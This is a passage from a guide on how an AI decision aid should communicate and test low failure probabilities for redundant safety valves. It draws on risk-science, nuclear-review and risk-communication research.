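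Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, accept that numerical estimates aren't always feasible or appropriate. They describe an intermediate approach that assigns numbers to otherwise qualitative assessments. Their example is Britain's National Risk Register, which uses standard scores to place threats in categories of likelihood and impact. A category helps only if it is narrow enough for the decision. A category from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ would include both acceptable and unacceptable valves.

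A precise figure with no basis is worse than none if it stops the engineer from looking further. But withholding a figure also has risks, because the engineer still has to decide and may use a worse guess instead. An aid that refuses too often is also of little use. When the aid withholds a figure, it should explain why and suggest what to do next.

### Which test or safeguard to suggest

The most useful test is one that could move the result across the threshold at a reasonable cost. Break-even points help identify it. For a single valve, the break-even failure probability is 0.0018, but distinguishing that from 0.0015 would take about 50,000 tests, or more than 20 years of monthly tests on 100 pairs. Testing pairs directly is no quicker, because by the rule of three, showing that a pair fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000 takes 30,000 joint demands without a failure, or 25 years with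 the same 100 pairs.

Checking the wiring diagram for a shared relay or power supply might take an afternoon. If the engineer finds one, the estimate of 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ no longer holds, and the model needs a new branch. If the engineer finds none, a manufacturing defect or maintenance error could still affect both valves, but there is one less reason to expect a high beta factor.

A second analysis is the obvious way to check the first for flaws. If each had a 1 per cent chance of being flawed and the two were independent, the chance that both were flawed would be 0.01 per cent, well below the break-even point of 0.2 per cent. But if a fifth of that 1 per cent came from flaws they shared, the chance that both were flawed would be back to about 0.2 per cent. The second analysis should therefore come from different people using different data, not from the same aid.

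If no affordable test can settle the question, the aid should suggest a safeguard that works whichever assumption is wrong. A third valve of a different design protects against many of the faults that two identical valves could share. The NRC expects companies to include such measures in the model, because a safeguard can have its own problems. If the third valve used the same power supply, for example, it would give no protection when that supply failed.

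Monitoring is cheaper, but it helps only if it gives a warning before harm occurs. The NRC wants companies to detect worsening performance long before it becomes a significant danger to the public. For the valves, the company could start with a few pairs in places where a failure would do little damage. Whenever one valve fails, it could look for a cause that could affect both valves in a pair. It could also agree in advance which findings would make it stop.

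## Write the statement and check that readers understand it

The pair's estimated failure probability of 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ is only just below the company's limit of 10⁻⁴, so the wording of the aid's answer could decide whether the engineer accepts the valves. The aid could give a bare figure:

> The probability of failure is about 2 in a million.

It could give a vague warning:

> Failure is very unlikely, but this estimate is uncertain and the true risk could be higher. Please consult a qualified engineer.

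Or it could give a full statement:

> When operators call on both valves, the chance that neither opens is about 8 in 100,000 (90 per cent range: 1 to 25 in 100,000). Your limit is 10 in 100,000. The estimate combines failure records for single valves with an unchecked assumption that 5 per cent of failures have a cause that disables both. If that share is above about 6 per cent, the chance that neither opens exceeds your limit. The estimate leaves out fires, a closed valve upstream and mistakes in this analysis. The evidence is weak because it includes no data on joint failures. A shared relay or power supply would invalidate the estimate, so it is worth checking for one before you accept the pair.

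Comparing the bare figure with the limit misleads the engineer. The pair seems to pass by a factor of 50, but the engineer cannot tell that the aid assumed independent failures.

Readers can't use the vague warning to make any comparison, because it would be just as true of one failure in 50 demands as of one in a billion. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues) gives an example of how such wording can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that Cuban exiles had about a 30 per cent chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro. But they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

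With the full statement, the engineer can see that the estimate is close to the limit, that the range extends well above it, and which check to make first. The range of 0.9 to 25 in 100,000 comes from putting the 5th and 95th percentiles for a single valve, about 0.00018 and 0.0047, into the common-cause formula. Even if the 5 per cent assumption is right, there is about a 23 per cent chance that the true probability is above the limit.

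### The parts of the statement

| Part | What a reader might do without it |
|---|---|
| The event and exposure | Mistake a probability per demand for a yearly one |
| A figure or bound | Guess what "very unlikely" means |
| A range | Assume that the true value must be below the limit |
| The basis | Give a guess as much weight as a maintenance record |
| The assumption that matters most | Check something that can't change the decision |
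| What the analysis left out | Think that the figure covers fires |
| How strong the knowledge is | Treat a judgement as if it were data |
| What would change the answer | Keep using the figure after somebody finds a shared relay |

Writers often leave out the exposure because it seems obvious. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, criticises "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" for this omission. It recommends naming the group and the period, as in "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes".

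The number of digits should match the precision of the evidence. The full statement rounds 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ to one digit because a second would mean little when the top of the range is almost 30 times the bottom. Rounding to the nearest power of ten would make the estimate equal to the limit and hide that it is actually below it. The statement also uses the same denominator throughout, so readers can compare 8, 10 and 25 directly.

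### A short version and a long one

An operator on shift needs an instruction more than a probability:

> Don't count on either valve as a backup for the other until engineering has checked them for shared parts. If one fails to open, report it and assume the other may fail too.

A reviewer needs enough detail to repeat the calculation:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and exposure | Neither valve opens when operators call on both; per demand, with about 12 demands a year |
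| Limit | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Mean estimate | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 9 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, with a beta factor of 5% |
| Other beta factors | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ at 1%; 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ at 10% |
| Break-even points | A beta factor of 6.3%, or a 0.2% chance of a serious flaw |
| Sources | Maintenance records for single valves (document, page and date); no source for the beta factor |
| Left out | Fires (about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ if every fire disables both valves); a closed valve upstream |
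| Strength of knowledge | Moderate for single valves; weak for the beta factor |
| Calculation | Fault tree, code, record of the run, model version, prompt and reviewer |
| Reopen if | Somebody finds a shared part, both valves fail in one test, or more than 8 of a year's 2,400 single-valve tests fail |

If the figure of 0.0015 is right, more than 8 failures in 2,400 tests should happen in only about one year in 85.

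The list resembles what Drouin and colleagues expect from a company that asks the NRC to approve a change. The company describes the scope of its model, the limits it used, the main assumptions and the effect of each kind of uncertainty, and argues that the result is acceptable. They also want both the total and a separate result for each hazard. Adding the fire figure to the valves' estimate would give 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, and a reader who saw only this total wouldn't know that about a fifth of it was a deliberate exaggeration.

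### Scales for likelihood and confidence

Several organisations have standard ways of stating how likely something is and how well they know it.

| Scheme | Likelihood | Quality of the knowledge | Lowest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Seven main terms, each with a range of probabilities | Five levels of confidence, based on the evidence and how far it agrees | "Exceptionally unlikely", 0 to 1% |
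| European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) | Nine terms, each with a range | A description of any uncertainty that the probability doesn't include | "Almost impossible", 0 to 1% |
| US intelligence agencies | Seven categories, each with a range | Low, moderate or high confidence | "Remote", 1 to 5% |
| Risk science | A probability or a range of probabilities | Strong, moderate or weak knowledge | None |

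The IPCC's likelihood words are too coarse for the valves, because "exceptionally unlikely" covers the aid's first answer, the common-cause estimate, the company's limit and even the failure of a single valve. An aid that reports tail probabilities should therefore give numbers.

The confidence scales are more useful, because a low rating for the valves suggests that a check could move the estimate a long way.

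Both writers and readers can confuse the probability and confidence scales. Friedman and colleagues point to a 2017 US intelligence report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Its glossary defined terms for seven ranges of probability, but its key judgements used none of them and gave only levels of confidence. Readers couldn't tell how likely the agencies thought each judgement was to be true.

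EFSA avoids some of this confusion by asking experts to put as much of their uncertainty as they can into the probability itself. The decision-maker then has one number to compare with a limit, but the experts may not be able to express all their doubts as a probability.

In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) recommend giving a probability together with a rating for the strength of the knowledge behind it. They use criteria from Roger Flage and Terje Aven (2009). Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts broadly agree and the process is well understood. It is weak if any of these is clearly missing, and moderate in between. The knowledge behind the valves' estimate is weak because no data support the beta factor, although the data on single valves are better.

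An estimate can get a weak rating even if the analysts did a good job. Wilson and colleagues note that a careful assessment with little data may be better than a careless one with plenty. They also suggest comparing probabilities with familiar events such as coin tosses. The common-cause estimate lies between the chances of 13 and 14 heads in a row, and the aid's first answer is close to the chance of 19. This comparison may mislead because 14 and 19 sound similar, although the common-cause estimate is about 35 times the aid's first answer.

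### How language models use probability words

When an aid describes its estimate in words, readers may take those words to mean a different probability. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to turn 11 expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people but usually gave them higher numbers. Their averages for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to about 96, while people's add up to 85. The gap was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. A reader who sees "unlikely" may therefore think the risk is lower than the model's estimate.

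The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. Most models gave a number reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance.

Models have more trouble describing how certain an estimate is. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of 100 probabilities from an imaginary forecasting system. For each set, the models chose one of the IPCC's likelihood terms and one of seven phrases from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". The researchers scored how well the order of the words matched the order of the numbers, with a penalty for unused words and a maximum score of 1.

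GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. When the researchers measured certainty by how much the probabilities varied, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the data showed. Giving them the exact values behind each set of probabilities didn't help, which suggests that the models have trouble choosing the words.

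*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes one remedy, training a model to choose phrases according to how people interpret them. For the valves, it is simpler not to let the model choose the wording. A program can insert the numbers, and an engineer can assign the rating for strength of knowledge from written criteria.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

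Some organisations leave out uncertainty because they fear losing their readers' trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether stating uncertainty lowers trust in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, some participants read only that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Others also saw either a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 or a sentence warning that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number.

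The exact format mattered too. In another experiment, the texts reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Trust in the number didn't fall significantly when readers saw the estimate followed by the range, but it did when they saw the range alone or "±99,000", although the limits were the same. The word "estimated" didn't make the figure seem less certain, and "around" had no effect in a later experiment. The engineer may therefore not realize from the "about" in "about two in a million" that the figure is uncertain.

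The researchers then tested the idea on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment answered questions. Adding a range made the unemployment figure seem less certain to readers but didn't significantly change their trust in it.

These figures described the present or the recent past, while a failure probability concerns the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested both a forecast and a current figure in a British survey of 2,309 people. Some read a forecast of 591 deaths a day from COVID-19 the following week, and others read the current figure. In both cases, a range had no significant effect on trust, while a warning without numbers made people trust the figure less. In the researchers' survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries, which used a current figure, a range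 lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a warning lowered it by 0.26.

Ranges don't reassure everyone. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a group of studies in which 25 to 49 per cent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of the opposite.

Van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that readers may also be right to lose some trust in an uncertain number. An engineer should trust the estimate for the valves less after learning that it rests on an unchecked assumption. The experiments support putting a range after the estimate, but they measured trust among the general public, not whether engineers make better decisions.

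### Making very small numbers understandable

People can misjudge a small probability in either direction. In experiments described in *High Stakes Decision Making*, many people offered nothing for insurance, apparently because they thought the chance of a loss was too small to matter. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* describes the opposite mistake. When an outcome is frightening enough, people may pay nearly as much to eliminate one risk as another that is 20 times more likely.

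Comparisons can help readers understand a low probability. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant, along with other risks, such as death in a car accident. They concluded that people need quite rich context, including comparisons at different points on the probability scale, to judge differences between low probabilities. For the valves, the aid could add that a single valve fails on 150 in 100,000 demands.

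The format of a number also affects how large it seems. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people rated the same risk about 30 points higher when they saw it as "1 in x" than when they saw a percentage. The formats "x in 100" and "x in 1,000" raised the rating by 11 and 13 points. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* found a similar effect with 534 people. Among those who saw a growth rate as "1 in x", 76.5 per cent considered it high or very high, compared with 54.1 per cent of those who saw a percentage. An aid should therefore use the same format for the estimate and the limit, rather than giving the estimate as "1 in 12,500" and the limit as "0.01 per cent".

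The smallest risk in the COVID-19 comparison was 0.1 per cent, more than 12 times the estimate for the valves. The differences between formats seemed to be shrinking at that level, and they may be smaller still at one in a million.

Pictures help with larger probabilities. *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?* asked women to rate how well they understood a risk of 0.4 in 100. Their median rating was 8 out of 10 for a description in words and 9 for a pie chart, and the ratings for words varied much more. But a slice showing 8 in 100,000 would be 0.03 degrees wide, too thin to see.

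### What coarse categories lose

Some analysts prefer broad categories because they think precise probabilities claim too much. Friedman and colleagues tested this using 888,328 forecasts of political events, such as election results and nuclear tests. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category and calculated how much this increased the Brier score, where a higher score is worse. The table shows the average increase for all forecasters and for "superforecasters", the top 2 per cent in each year.

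| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, as US intelligence agencies define them | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three | 12% | 236% |
| Two | 31% | 562% |

The superforecasters' losses look large partly because their original scores were very good. But rounding removed useful information from their forecasts in every part of the scale.

Rounding ordinary forecasters' extreme probabilities had mixed results. When Friedman and colleagues replaced all of these forecasters' probabilities below about 14 per cent with 7 per cent, the average Brier score got 3.4 per cent worse, but the median change was a slight improvement. Under a logarithmic score, rounding improved both the average and the median. Small differences between low probabilities are useful only if the forecaster can tell them apart.

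The same applies to an AI aid. Rounding two in a million to 7 per cent would make it 35,000 times too high, so broad categories are unsuitable for the valves. But "two in a million" may not be informative either, since the aid may be unable to distinguish it from two in 100,000. We can't tell from the political forecasts where the ability to distinguish small probabilities ends. For the logarithmic score, Friedman and colleagues counted a forecast of zero as 1 per cent.

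### How an aid's wording affects its users

Users need to reject an aid's wrong answers without rejecting its right ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's advice, but no more accurate. It also cites a finding that an AI's observed accuracy affects acceptance more than its stated confidence. An engineer will almost never see whether a tail probability was right, and may trust the aid because it answers everyday questions well.

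An aid can also change how people judge probabilities when they work alone. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94 per cent of the time, then took a test without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. A second saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were often close to 0 or 100 per cent, and a third saw only the AI's yes-or-no predictions.

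Only the first group became better calibrated. Its average calibration error, measured as a component of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, mainly because people gave fewer extreme answers. All three groups became slightly better at classifying the cells, with no clear difference between them.

This doesn't justify adjusting the valves' estimate to make users more careful. Half the cells in the experiment were cancerous, so it made sense to move a doubtful estimate towards 50 per cent there, but it wouldn't for valves. The experiment also measured what people had learned, not how well they decided with the AI's help. A company can teach its engineers about overconfidence separately and still give them its best estimate.

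### Which parts have evidence behind them

| Part of the format | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An estimate followed by a range | Experiments on trust, mostly with ordinary statistics |
| Numbers instead of broad categories | Tests on political forecasts, with mixed results for low probabilities |
| Comparisons with other risks | Experiments with accident probabilities at a chemical plant |
| The basis, main assumptions and omissions | Established practice in nuclear reviews, which isn't the same as a test of readers' understanding |
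| A strength-of-knowledge rating | A recommendation from risk science |
| A break-even point and a next check | A proposal, based on sensitivity analysis |
| The whole statement in one paragraph | A proposal |

Wilson and colleagues also propose an "AI Risk Report Card" that combines several of these parts, but say researchers still need to test whether it is useful.

A company can start with a small test of its own. It could give the statement to ten engineers who haven't worked on the valves and ask them these questions:

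1. What event does the figure describe, and is it per demand or per year?
2. Is the estimate above or below the limit?
3. Could the true probability be above the limit?
4. What does the estimate leave out?
5. What would you check first?

If a fifth of all engineers would misread the statement, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of the ten will. Such mistakes can be hard to predict. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026) tested ways of warning people that their posts might identify them. One design showed "k = 100", meaning that the details in a post could apply to 100 people. One participant read it as a 100 per cent chance of identification, and another as the highest possible risk score.

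The company could compare the three answers about the valves in a larger trial. It would give each version to a different group, include some cases where the aid is wrong, and count how often people accept right and wrong answers. If the full statement reduces acceptance of both equally, it has only made people more suspicious.

### Test the aid before using it

The company should also test whether the aid can produce a sound statement in the first place.

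| Test | Example | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Ask the same question ten times | The same inputs, method and result |
| Rewording | Replace "fails to open" with "stays shut" | The same result |
| Changed numbers format | Write 0.0015 as 0.15% or 15 in 10,000 | The same result |
| Changed units | Ask for failures per year with monthly use | 12 times the probability per demand |
| A known tiny answer | Ask for the chance of 19 heads in a row | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
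| A new dependency | Add a relay that serves both valves and fails once in 10,000 demands | An increase of about 10⁻⁴ |
| No basis for a number | Ask about a new valve with no data | No figure, and a request for what is missing |

Each test should change only one thing, so that the company knows what caused any difference. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) does this to study how models choose between gambles. One of its variants writes 50 per cent as 0.50 and keeps everything else the same.

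A model needs to answer consistently, but consistent answers can still be poor. In the tests by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave identical answers every time, including on certainty, where it chose its words poorly. The company therefore needs questions with known answers as well as repeated questions. It should write new ones, because the model may have seen published questions in training. For tail probabilities, it should measure errors as ratios.

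A test with questions that the aid shouldn't answer with a number should also include similar questions that it should. Otherwise, an aid that always refuses would pass. For example, the company could ask about a valve with no records, then add the records and ask again. The aid should give a number only the second time.

A short test can reveal a bad aid but can't show that an aid is good enough for the valves. An aid that passes 20 independent tests could still have an error rate as high as 14 per cent (the 95 per cent upper bound). The break-even point for the valves is a serious flaw in 0.2 per cent of analyses, and showing that the aid's rate is lower would take about 1,500 analyses in a row without such a flaw. The company should repeat its tests whenever the model, the prompt or the tools change, because earlier results may no longer apply.

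Few companies will run 1,500 tests in advance, but they can keep collecting evidence once the aid is in use. A log of near misses should record each mistake that somebody caught before it affected a decision, with the question, the aid's answer, the correct answer and how the person noticed. It should also record how many answers people checked, because five mistakes in 50 answers imply a much higher error rate than five in 5,000.

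People tend to check answers that look strange, so the log will miss mistakes that look plausible unless somebody also checks a random sample. Suppose the aid gives 1,000 answers in a year, and an engineer checks 100 at random and finds five serious mistakes. The other 900 probably contain about 45 more, and the company should look for them before relying on any of those answers.
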